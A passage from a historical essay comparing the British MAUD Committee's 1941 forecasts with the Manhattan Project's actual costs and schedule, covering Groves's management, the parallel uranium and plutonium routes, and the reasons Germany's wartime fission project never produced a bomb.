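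| Material for one bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 | 64 kg of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235 |
| Explosive force | Destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost of the separation plant | £5 million ($20 million) | At least $870 million |
| Output | 1 kg a day, or three bombs a month | About one bomb every two months |
| First bomb | Material ready by the end of 1943 | Dropped on 6 August 1945 |

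The physics was better than the table suggests. According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb contained more than twice the critical mass for its design, so it would have worked with much less uranium. The committee's forecast of explosive force per kilogram of material was also quite good, at about 160 tons of TNT compared with an actual 200. Ord gives the committee's total prediction as 3,600 tons, while the committee's text says 1,800. He may be counting all the energy released, whereas the committee's figure refers to destructive effect.

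The cost estimate was much worse. Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants cost more than 40 times as much as the committee expected. He takes the estimate to be for ten bombs a year, although the text gives the rate as three a month. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves later said to expect successive gun-type bombs about every sixty days. Each held 64 kilograms of uranium, so the American plants were producing roughly a kilogram a day, the rate that the committee had proposed. The Americans got fewer bombs than the committee expected because each bomb used more uranium, and they paid far more for about the same daily output.

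Part of that overrun arose because the Americans built plants for several separation methods at once, in case some failed. But their gaseous diffusion plant alone cost more than twenty times the committee's figure. The committee had assumed the plant would use only existing types of gauze, and nobody had yet tested even a 20-stage model of it. The committee warned that no small experiment could test the principle of the bomb itself, but it was confident about the chemical engineering.

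The time forecast was more accurate. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, expected the material to be ready about two and a half years after the report. The Americans took just under three years from Groves's appointment in September 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima, and they spent far more money. An accurate cost estimate might well have ended the British effort in 1941, when Britain was at war and the committee was already having trouble finding enough scientists.

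To illustrate the damage, the committee cited the explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, which destroyed almost everything within about three-quarters of a mile. It counted the "large moral effect" among the bomb's advantages. Its general statement and recommendations did not mention Frisch and Peierls's doubt about killing civilians. The committee also argued that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would risk being without such a weapon unless the world disarmed completely.

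The British government acted quickly on the report. It went through the Ministry of Aircraft Production, a scientific advisory committee and the Chiefs of Staff, but after much private lobbying Winston Churchill decided to proceed before their formal advice reached him, according to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*. The government set up an organisation with the deliberately dull name Tube Alloys to run the project. In its report, the committee had already recommended continued collaboration with the United States, while noting that the Americans were mostly working on uranium as a source of power.

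### Briggs's safe and Oliphant's visit

American officials had several chances to learn what the British had found. Kenneth Bainbridge of Harvard and Charles Lauritsen of the California Institute of Technology attended some of the committee's meetings. In July 1941 the London office of Bush's organisation sent him a draft of the report. The draft arrived days after a National Academy of Sciences review had disappointed him, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Energy Department. Gosling writes that it appealed because it offered a specific plan, from scientists the Americans trusted, for a weapon that might be ready during the war.

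The British also sent the report to Briggs, who still ran the uranium work, and heard nothing. Oliphant flew to the United States at the end of August, officially to discuss radar. He visited Briggs and found that Briggs had put the report in his safe without showing it to his committee. A summary reached Moscow in September, around the time the American scientists were learning of the findings.

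Oliphant then spoke to the committee himself. In Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, committee member Samuel Allison, a Chicago physicist, recalls Oliphant insisting that they work on the bomb and nothing else. Oliphant told them that the bomb would cost $25 million, an estimate that proved badly wrong, and that Britain did not have the money or the manpower.

The most important person Oliphant persuaded was Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley and had the reputation and energy to press the matter. Oliphant also spoke to Conant, Bush and Fermi. Lawrence went to Arthur Compton, who was leading the Academy's reviews, and in late September they put the case to Conant at Compton's house in Chicago. Lawrence also argued that plutonium, which his laboratory had identified the previous winter, could make a bomb. The MAUD Committee had not known of the Berkeley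 work. Mark Chadwick notes that Conant later credited both the British findings and Lawrence's plutonium proposal with making the government take the bomb more seriously.

Ord gives Oliphant and Lawrence much of the credit for the American commitment. Their part is easy to overstate, since Bush and Conant had read the draft weeks before Oliphant landed, so Bush did not need Briggs's copy. But Bush had not yet decided to build a bomb, and his own advisers had given him little support for doing so. Oliphant took the British case to the physicists whose judgement Bush relied on. Without Oliphant, Bush would probably still have acted that autumn or winter, but with weaker backing from the scientists who would have to do the work.

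### October to December 1941

Thomson gave Conant the official report on 3 October. Six days later Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt at the White House. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, Roosevelt authorised Bush to find out whether the Americans could make a bomb and what it would cost. Construction would need a further decision from the President, though this meeting is often treated as the decision to build the bomb.

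Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt chose not to follow that example and reserved policy questions for a small group at the top of government. Bush then instructed the American scientists to leave policy alone and work on the bomb, an order that Ord considers a serious mistake.

Meanwhile, Bush wanted an independent check on the British conclusions. Compton's committee prepared a third Academy review without access to the MAUD report, which Bush and Conant kept to themselves. The two inquiries were not fully separate, however. In an appendix, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) cited a secret British calculation of how much of the uranium would split before the bomb blew itself apart. The committee had also heard of a British estimate of the blast but had not seen the calculation behind it. In October, Harold Urey and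 George Pegram, both of Columbia, visited Britain for Bush's organisation. James Chadwick told them that he put the chance of an explosive reaction at 99 percent, given pure uranium-235.

The Academy's report, dated 6 November, was more cautious than the British one about almost everything except whether the bomb would work. Compton and his colleagues thought its success was "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". They estimated that it would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a wide range due mainly to uncertainty in the same cross-section that Frisch and Peierls had misjudged. They expected the separation plant to cost between $50 million and $100 million and everything else perhaps another $30 million, which was several times the British figure but still far too low.

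They were also pessimistic about the damage a bomb would do. They thought much of the energy would turn into heat and estimated that each kilogram would do as much damage as 30 tons of TNT, less than a fifth of what the MAUD figures implied. On that basis, destroying Germany's military and industrial targets would take one to ten tons of uranium-235. They still recommended going ahead and predicted, three years and nine months before Hiroshima, that bombs could be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

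The committee asked for a few million dollars immediately for trial separators and samples of uranium-235. It wanted an experienced development engineer in charge of separation and suggested reorganising the whole programme. Bush received the report before the end of November. On 6 December Conant told the uranium section in Washington that the prospect of a bomb now justified an all-out effort. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day, and Roosevelt approved production on 19 January 1942.

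## How three years of construction were kept to schedule

After Pearl Harbor the American scientists had official backing but no organisation yet that could build factories. On 18 December 1941 the uranium section met in "an atmosphere of enthusiasm and urgency", according to Smyth's report (Atomic Archive copy), and gave Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work on separating isotopes with magnets. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". By Gosling's account, the project had suffered from a lack of money and deadlines until that spring, after which it was well funded but short of time.

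### The Army and Leslie Groves

In May 1942 Conant and the heads of the research groups compared four ways of producing bomb material. Three separated uranium-235, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. They could not decide which was best, so on 23 May they recommended building pilot plants for all four and planning full production. University scientists could not manage construction on that scale, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over sites, materials and engineering. The Corps would receive about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget, and Bush's own organisation would keep about $30 million for research and pilot plants.

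The Army started slowly. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. He also struggled to get a high enough priority rating, which the wartime government used to ration scarce materials. A project with a low rating could have money and still get no steel or copper.

Leslie Groves, who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon, replaced Marshall as head of the project on 17 September. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site, later called Oak Ridge, and secured a higher priority rating. Copper was still scarce despite the new rating, and the magnets for one plant needed so much of it that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils instead.

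A visit to Chicago that October best shows how Groves managed. The scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory disagreed about how to design a reactor for making plutonium, and Compton was waiting for better measurements. Groves gave them a week to decide. He told them that a wrong decision was better than none, and that time was worth more than money, so if no design stood out they should pursue more than one. They chose a large reactor cooled by helium, and less than five months later the project replaced it with one cooled by water. The first decision was wrong, but by then engineers had studied both designs in enough detail to see why the helium one would be hard to build.

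Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief aide, called him "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for" but said he would pick Groves as his boss again.

### Several routes at once

Ord points out that the Americans repeatedly pursued all their options together. Most projects back the most promising option and keep the others in reserve. In November 1942 Groves's supervising committee cancelled the centrifuge because the test machines kept shaking apart, but it sent the other three methods straight to full-scale construction. Groves added a fifth method, thermal diffusion, in 1944. The shares of cost below are Ord's.

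| Route and site | How it works | Share of cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation (the Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge) | A magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter isotope bends more | 24% | Brought uranium to the final concentration for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25, Oak Ridge) | The lighter isotope passes slightly faster through very fine barriers | 26% | Partly enriched uranium for Y-12 in 1945 |
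| Thermal diffusion (S-50, Oak Ridge) | The lighter isotope gathers near a hot wall | 1% | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants in 1945 |
| Centrifuge (University of Virginia and Westinghouse) | A spinning cylinder throws the heavier isotope outwards | Not listed separately | None |
| Plutonium (pilot plant X-10 at Oak Ridge, full plant at Hanford) | Reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists then extract | 1% and 20% | Material for the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs |

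A made-up example shows how this saves time. Suppose there are three routes, each with an even chance of working, and it takes a year to find out that a route has failed. If a government tries them one after another, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing on schedule, a 25 percent chance of finishing a year late, a 12.5 percent chance of finishing two years late, and a 12.5 percent chance of never finishing. If it starts all three together, the chance that at least one works on schedule rises to 87.5 percent, but it may pay three times as much, mostly for plants that turn out to be unnecessary.

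The example assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons and that money is easier to find than time. Money was easier to find than time in wartime America, but the routes' risks were only partly unrelated. All the plants competed for the same workers and materials, and a higher estimate of the critical mass would delay every uranium route at once. Ord argues that the project had enough scientists for parallel work because separating uranium mostly took labour, and the project could move its scientists to plutonium, where it needed them more.

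None of the uranium plants was good enough alone, so they could not substitute for one another. Y-12 produced too little. K-25 had no usable barrier until late in 1944, and Groves had already given up on using it for full enrichment in the summer of 1943. Thermal diffusion could never reach the concentration a bomb needed. In 1945 Nichols worked out a schedule that used the plants in combination, a benefit of building several that nobody had counted on in 1942. The weaker methods supplied partly enriched uranium to Y-12, which completed the enrichment.

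The project almost missed thermal diffusion. Philip Abelson had developed it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme, and Bush and Conant had judged in 1942 that it would take too long. In April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that Abelson's process enriched uranium only slightly, but that its output could feed Y-12. The power station for K-25 was nearly complete and could supply the steam the process needed. Abelson's plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build one with 2,142.

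Ord thinks dropping the centrifuge was one of the project's few mistakes. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work after the war, and they proved about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. The improvements were fairly minor, but the wartime engineers had kept adjusting a poor basic design. It is less clear that they would have found the right design by 1945.

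### The first reactor

On 1 December 1942, before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, Groves instructed the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. DuPont had warned him the month before that it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 only in the best circumstances, and that it thought the chances were low.

Fermi's team achieved the reaction the next afternoon, in a racket court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Compton had chosen the place without telling Groves or the scientific committee in charge. When they found out in November, they worried about a runaway reaction in a crowded city, and Groves spent several days with a group of scientists before he was satisfied that the danger was small. The reactor contained 400 tons of graphite, a hundred times what the Uranium Committee had recommended buying in 1939,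 along with six tons of uranium metal and fifty tons of uranium oxide. It ran at half a watt, and ten days later at 200 watts.

Fermi's reactor experiment changed few decisions about whether to build, although it is often treated as the moment when the project became possible. A review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already endorsed going ahead. The reactor also had no cooling system, which a production reactor would need along with heavy shielding and elaborate controls.

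The schedule influenced the choice of coolant for the Hanford reactors. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, is at least one. Pipes and coolant lower k by absorbing neutrons. Fermi's measurements gave a higher k than anyone had expected, which left enough spare neutrons to cool the reactor with ordinary water. Helium would have absorbed fewer neutrons, but DuPont's engineers feared that they could not get the compressors in time or make the shell airtight. In February 1943 they accepted the water-cooled design.

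On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the full programme, on the basis of a report from Bush that itemised about $500 million.

### Building before the designs were finished

Pursuing several methods in parallel protected the schedule in case one failed. Groves also saved time within each method by starting construction before the research was finished.

Y-12 shows the advantages and drawbacks of building before the design was finished. In January 1943 Groves told its contractors to have the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 separating tanks, running by 1 July. The scientists had not finished designing the tanks, and draughtsmen soon could not produce blueprints fast enough for the builders. That July Los Alamos reported that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, so Groves doubled the size of the complex. When operators started the first racetrack in the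 autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down on 15 December. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

A pilot plant would probably have exposed most of these faults. But the contractors would have needed months to build and test one before starting on the full-scale plant, so skipping it may well have saved time despite the breakdowns.

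Gosling's account shows that DuPont kept the pilot stage for plutonium, although he writes that the project eliminated it "entirely". The company insisted on building a smaller reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge, called X-10, which started up in November 1943 and accounted for one percent of the total cost. Chemists there found that the process chosen for concentrating plutonium did not work well, in time for Hanford to change it. Before Hanford had produced any plutonium, samples from X-10 also let Los Alamos discover that the planned plutonium bomb would fail.

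DuPont was cautious about the main reactor too, and some of the Chicago scientists complained. The first Hanford reactor started on 27 September 1944, ran for a few hours and then slowly lost power until it stopped. It restarted the next morning and did the same. Xenon, a gas formed by fission, was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could replace them. DuPont's engineers had installed many more tubes for uranium than the physicists thought necessary. The operators filled the extra tubes, which raised the power enough to overcome the xenon. They removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on 2 February 1945. Without the spare tubes, engineers would have had to build a larger reactor or alter one that was already dangerously radioactive.

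### The bill

Ord puts the cost of the US programme at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. He took the monthly spending from *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the first volume of an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, and added $76 million for modified bombers and crew training. Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian and could use classified files, although its officials could modify what he wrote. Gosling gives a higher total of about $2.2 billion, probably because it includes spending after the war ended.

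Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, Hanford for 20 percent and Los Alamos for 4 percent. About two thirds of all spending went on construction. The Americans therefore had to commit most of the money before they knew whether the plants would work.

Just over half of the total was spent in 1944, when the programme used about 0.4 percent of US GDP. (Ord elsewhere gives the peak as a two-thousandth of GDP, or 0.05 percent, but his own figures put the total at 0.75 percent of a year's GDP, and half of that is nearly 0.4 percent.) This was a huge sum for a weapon that might not work, but small compared with the rest of the war. The United States spent three times as much on tanks, and the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of fighting.

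In June 1944 contractors employed a little over 125,000 people on the project, almost one in every thousand Americans, not counting several thousand military personnel. Conditions were bad and workers often left, so about half a million people worked on the project at some point. Planners first designed the town of Oak Ridge for 13,000 residents, but by September 1945 it had 75,000.

### The plutonium crisis of July 1944

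Until the summer of 1944, Los Alamos expected to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, much like the uranium one. The gun method was familiar, and plutonium was expected to be quicker to produce. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of weapons engineering, gave low priority to the alternative, implosion, which Seth Neddermeyer and a small group were working on. Its prospects improved late in 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that a faster implosion could work with less plutonium and be ready sooner. Oppenheimer then brought in George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, to develop it.

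Seaborg had warned about an isotope in reactor plutonium that would make a gun-type bomb fizzle. Measurements on plutonium from X-10 confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the project stopped work on the plutonium gun. Hanford was ten weeks from starting up, and Los Alamos did not know how to use the plutonium it would produce. The plant was taking a fifth of the project's money, and the Army was spending about $100 million a month overall.

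On 7 August Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, a new timetable. He promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. Implosion bombs would be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. Otherwise, the United States would have only one bomb that summer and would wait months for another.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that summer. He had divided it mostly by field, into theory, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and weapons engineering. Now he set up two divisions for implosion. Robert Bacher's ran experiments and designed the bomb, and Kistiakowsky's developed the explosives. Hans Bethe continued to lead the theorists, while Parsons concentrated on assembling and delivering the whole weapon.

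In the autumn Groves and Conant found more people. Conant moved as many scientists as he could from Chicago and Oak Ridge, hired every civilian machinist he could find, and arranged for technically skilled Army enlisted men to fill the gaps. Hartley Rowe, an industrial engineer, helped the laboratory move from research to production. Oppenheimer froze the uranium design in February 1945 and the implosion design in March. He also set up a committee of three senior scientists to keep the implosion work moving towards a test that July.

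The laboratory recovered quickly partly because Neddermeyer and Kistiakowsky had already begun a small, very cheap implosion programme, another of the project's parallel routes. Ord suggests that ignorance also helped, because if the scientists had understood the plutonium problem earlier, they might have found implosion so daunting that they abandoned plutonium altogether.

The plutonium bomb was worth rescuing because uranium bombs would be ready only about every sixty days. After implosion succeeded, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* forecast three bombs a month in August, rising to seven in December.

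### What money could not buy

Ord divides the work into "grind", which advances steadily with money and ordinary labour, and "insight", where a few highly talented people can produce sudden progress. Most of the uranium work was grind, so if Y-12 produced too little, Groves could build more racetracks. Implosion depended much more on insight, and doubling the budget of Los Alamos would not have doubled the number of people who understood the physics of explosives.

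The cost figures understate how much the project depended on its scientists. All the scientific work, including Los Alamos, accounted for about 8 percent of the spending. Ord cites an estimate from the Atomic Heritage Foundation that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Radar and other war work needed physicists too, and no country could train many more of the best ones in six years. American universities had produced a large supply before the war, and Hitler had added to it by driving Jewish scientists out of Europe.

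Ord believes that the implosion bomb would probably have come too late without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and Edward Teller. The case is strong for the first two but less clear for Teller. Oppenheimer let him leave the implosion work to study the hydrogen bomb, and in mid-1944 Rudolf Peierls joined Bethe's group to make up for his absence.

The two kinds of work also overlapped. K-25 was the most expensive plant, but it could not enrich uranium until someone had worked out how to make a good barrier, a metal sheet that had millions of microscopic holes per square inch and would not be corroded by uranium gas. Groves paid for a crash programme to find one, but for over a year he could not tell when it would succeed. Spending also helped to free experts for work where they were needed. Once DuPont's engineers had taken over the reactors, the Chicago laboratory could spare physicists for Los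 Alamos.

### Forecasts and results

The project's leaders made several predictions about when a bomb would be ready.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's first Academy review: no bomb before 1945 | Correct |
| November 1941 | Compton's third review: bombs within three or four years | Correct, after three years and eight months to the Trinity test |
| March 1942 | Bush: a bomb possible in 1944 | At least six months too early |
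| December 1942 | Bush: possibly in the first half of 1945, and probably no sooner | Two weeks too early for Trinity, five for Hiroshima |
| August 1944 | Groves: a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 | Used on 6 August |
| August 1944 | Groves: implosion bombs by the end of June 1945, if experiments succeeded | Tested on 16 July, used on 9 August |

Later forecasts were not always more accurate. Bush's forecast in March 1942 was further off than Compton's had been the previous autumn, because new calculations had suggested that a bomb might need less uranium. By the end of that summer, Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley had doubled the estimate of the uranium needed. The British MAUD Committee was the most optimistic, expecting the material by the end of 1943.

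Bush's forecast of December 1942 was wrong about the date by only a few weeks, even though he made it before anyone knew about the xenon, the plutonium isotope or the long search for a barrier. The final bill, however, was almost four times the $500 million he had itemised. When something went wrong, Groves usually kept to the date by building more, which raised the cost.

Groves's timetable of August 1944 was a target as well as a prediction. He promised the uranium bomb for a particular day, then had a year and a very large budget to meet that date. Gosling thinks only the most optimistic people on the project would have agreed with him at the time. Groves was less successful with implosion, where money helped less. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum of 23 April, Groves (1945) admitted that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring.

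Groves wanted to finish before the war ended, but no one knew when that would be. In early 1945 he was still proposing new uranium plants to be completed in February 1946, because many people expected Japan to fight until the summer of 1946.

### Two bombs, three days apart

Ord counts the three-day gap between the two bombings as further evidence of good scheduling, but the dates of the attacks depended on more than the factories.

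Planners had already written, in a memorandum of 24 July 1945 published by the National Security Archive (1945), that at first there "must be a gap of three days" between successive bombs of any type. Gosling recounts that the next day Stimson and George Marshall issued an order, written by Groves, to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The order also directed the Air Force to drop further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", according to The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*. A bomb finished early could therefore have waited for the order or for clear skies, so the date of the attack would not show whether it was ready early.

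On 24 July, Stimson told Truman that the uranium bomb might be ready as early as 1 August and certainly by 10 August, and that the plutonium bomb would be available by 6 August. Either bomb could have been ready first, with a gap of a few hours to five days between them.

The next plutonium bomb gives a small independent check on the scheduling. In July the planners expected it on 24 August. On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the factories had gained four days and that the bomb should be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Japan surrendered before his forecast could be tested, but by then he was apparently predicting production to within about a week.

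The uranium and plutonium programmes were very different, yet they finished within weeks of each other after nearly three years. Groves habitually sent money and people to whichever route was in trouble, which would tend to bring their finishing dates together. But the dates were also close partly because the plutonium gun failed. Plutonium began to reach Los Alamos in quantity in May 1945, so if the simpler gun design had worked, a plutonium bomb might have been ready a month or two before the uranium one.

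## Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany had a government fission project before the United States did, and in the spring of 1942 its reactor experiments were about as advanced as Fermi's. Three years later Germany had no bomb, no bomb design and no working reactor. The main reason is that nobody, including the scientists, ever asked for the factories needed to make a bomb. The officials in charge thought a bomb would come too late for the war and paid for research instead. Historians broadly agree on this but still argue about why the physicists asked for so little.

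### A few dozen scientists

Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, called together the first group of scientists in April 1939. When war broke out that September, Karl Becker of the Army Ordnance Office took over the project and put Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, in charge of it. Diebner held the Army's lowest rank for academics, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Becker killed himself in April 1940, after the military command blamed his office for ammunition shortages. His successor, Emil Leeb, had no ties to science and mainly wanted to keep politicians out of the office's work.

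The Army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. It made Diebner acting director, with Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, as an adviser, as the historian Mark Walker describes in *Eine Waffenschmiede*. Heisenberg became director in 1942. The work was scattered over nine separate programmes, three of them on reactors, according to *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (2022). Walker's overview for the Deutsches Museum puts the staff in the first two years of the war at a few dozen scientists. The whole wartime budget was an estimated 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, about half of what the Americans spent on electricity for Y-12 alone.

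This small group studied both reactors and possible bomb materials. In a report of December 1939 and February 1940, Heisenberg worked out the theory of a reactor and concluded that natural uranium would need either heavy water or very pure carbon as a moderator. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth tried to separate uranium-235 with Clusius's thermal diffusion tube, the method that Frisch and Peierls had feared the Germans would use. The tube hardly worked with the only practical uranium gas, so they gave it up in the autumn of 1941 and turned to centrifuges. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, realised that a reactor would produce a new element usable as an explosive, and in 1941 he drafted a patent application that mentioned its use in a bomb.

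Around May 1942, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a pile in Leipzig that gave out more neutrons than its source put in. Fermi's group reached the same stage in June or July. Neither pile could sustain a chain reaction. The Leipzig pile used 140 kilograms of heavy water and 570 kilograms of uranium, while Fermi already had 32 tonnes of graphite. The two countries were level only in reactor physics. By then Seaborg's group had made and tested plutonium, Roosevelt had approved production, and the Americans were planning the production plants.

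### The Army's review

In December 1941 the German advance stalled outside Moscow, and the Army ordered its researchers to stop any work that would not produce results in time for the war. Army Ordnance reviewed the uranium project in February 1942. Its report, *Energy Production from Uranium*, described uranium-235 and element 94 (plutonium) as possible explosives and gave a rough estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms for the material a bomb would need. Compton's committee in Washington had given a similar range, 2 to 100 kilograms, three months earlier.

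The plans in the report were much less ambitious than its introduction. Popp and colleagues point out that the introduction and conclusion praise element 94, but the technical chapters, based on 140 secret papers, contain no work on it. The report proposed to get a reactor running, turn it into a usable machine and then consider it as a power source, particularly for ships. It said nobody could yet reliably judge the prospects for an explosive. The Army decided that the project would not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to the civilian Reich Research Council.

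The scientists now needed another patron, partly to avoid being sent to the front. In a talk to political leaders, Heisenberg called uranium-235 and element 94 explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". He did not promise a bomb in time for the war, but argued that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on one. In June he and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and Speer agreed to support the research but not to build an industry around it.

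Compton had given the American government the same forecast, three or four years, in November 1941, and it was one of the reasons the Americans went ahead. They could wait until 1945 for a weapon. Germany was fighting the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States at once, and could win only if it won sooner. Its officials also turned out to be right about the timing. The Americans needed almost three years from Groves's appointment to the first test, so a German project that started in the spring of 1942 and moved just as fast would have finished in early 1945, when Allied armies were already on German soil.

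The historians' evidence points to officials below Hitler as the ones who decided against a bomb, although some accounts say that he made the decision himself in June 1942. In Walker's overview, Army Ordnance gave the project up and Speer then supported the research. Speer later said that work towards a bomb ended in the autumn of 1942, and that a bomb would have taken all of Germany's productive capacity and could not have been ready before 1947. There was also no plan for an industrial programme that Hitler could have rejected. After the war Heisenberg told his colleagues that they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942.

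### The graphite measurement

A popular explanation for the German failure is that one physicist, Walther Bothe, made a mistake. In January 1941 he and Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that carbon would not work as a moderator, which left the project dependent on scarce heavy water. After the war Heisenberg said that Bothe had let air into the gaps between his graphite blocks.

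*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructs the experiment with modern data. The table gives the absorption cross-sections in thousandths of a barn.

| | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, the purest that Germany made in quantity | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure carbon, according to Bothe | 7.5 | 3.2 |
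| Highest value at which a carbon reactor could work, according to Karl-Heinz Höcker | 7.8 | – |
| American graphite used in Fermi's first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |

To find out how much of the absorption came from impurities, Bothe burned a sample of the graphite and tested the ash. The ash absorbed little, so he attributed the absorption to the carbon itself. But the graphite contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons very strongly. Much of the boron had escaped as vapour during the burning, by a process that chemists did not understand until the 1950s. Air gaps were not the cause, because air filling even one percent of the volume would have more than doubled the measured absorption.

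Fermi ran into the same puzzle in New York within two weeks of Bothe. His graphite ash absorbed less than half of what the manufacturer's boron measurement implied. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping, while the manufacturer's physicist thought this unlikely. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle made the same guess as Szilard in April 1941 and went on to measure the boron. (The Germans could not compare their figure with Fermi's, because Szilard had persuaded him not to publish it.)

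The Army's report of February 1942 mentioned the boron and acknowledged that carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found. It still rejected graphite, because a purer grade seemed practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues think this judgment was correct for Germany. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, and one in Pennsylvania had found a local supply with unusually little boron. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg after the war that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for research. But the firm would probably have used hotter furnaces, which do not remove boron.

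Bothe's result was therefore right for the graphite he could get, though wrong for carbon itself. It helps to explain why Germany had no large reactor, but not why nobody planned for plutonium. Popp and colleagues date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the measurement they say it was based on. If that date is correct, the measurement supported a choice the Army had already made.

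### Heavy water and the last reactor

Heavy water makes up about one part in 6,000 of ordinary water, and separating it takes a great deal of electricity. The only large producer was the Norsk Hydro plant at Rjukan in Norway, which Germany occupied in 1940. The Army's report put the plant's original output at 20 litres a year. The Germans raised output to about a tonne a year and eventually, with a better process developed by Harteck, to 180 kilograms a month.

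Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water cells in February 1943, American bombers hit the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany.

These attacks badly slowed the reactor work, but they do not explain why Germany did not build a bomb, because the first successful attack came a year after the Army had given up the project. Even without sabotage, Germany would have had little heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor contained about 6,300 kilograms, almost three years of Norwegian production at its best rate. The Army's report described ways of making many times the Norwegian output inside Germany, but nobody built the plants. Norwegian heavy water was cheaper, since Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries.

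The last experiment, B-VIII, took place in the spring of 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. Heisenberg's team hung hundreds of uranium cubes in about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water. The pile multiplied the neutrons from its source nearly sevenfold. In the simplest model, this multiplication equals 1/(1 − k), where k is the ratio that Fermi had measured for his own pile. That puts k at about 0.85, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. American troops of the Alsos mission dismantled the pile in April.

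A somewhat larger pile would probably have worked, but it would not have brought Germany close to a bomb. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 300 kilowatts and would have needed more than 70 years at that power to make the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Hanford had three reactors of 250 megawatts each.

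### Could Germany have afforded it?

Germany did pay for one enormous weapons programme in these years, the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues use it to gauge what the country could spend on an untried weapon. The table below uses their exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar.

| | Dollars | Marks | Share of V-2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 4 million | 10 million | 0.5% |
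| Los Alamos, to the end of 1945 | 74 million | 185 million | 9% |
| Hanford, to the end of 1945 | 390 million | 975 million | 49% |
| V-2 rocket | 800 million | 2 billion | 100% |
| Oak Ridge | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 150% |

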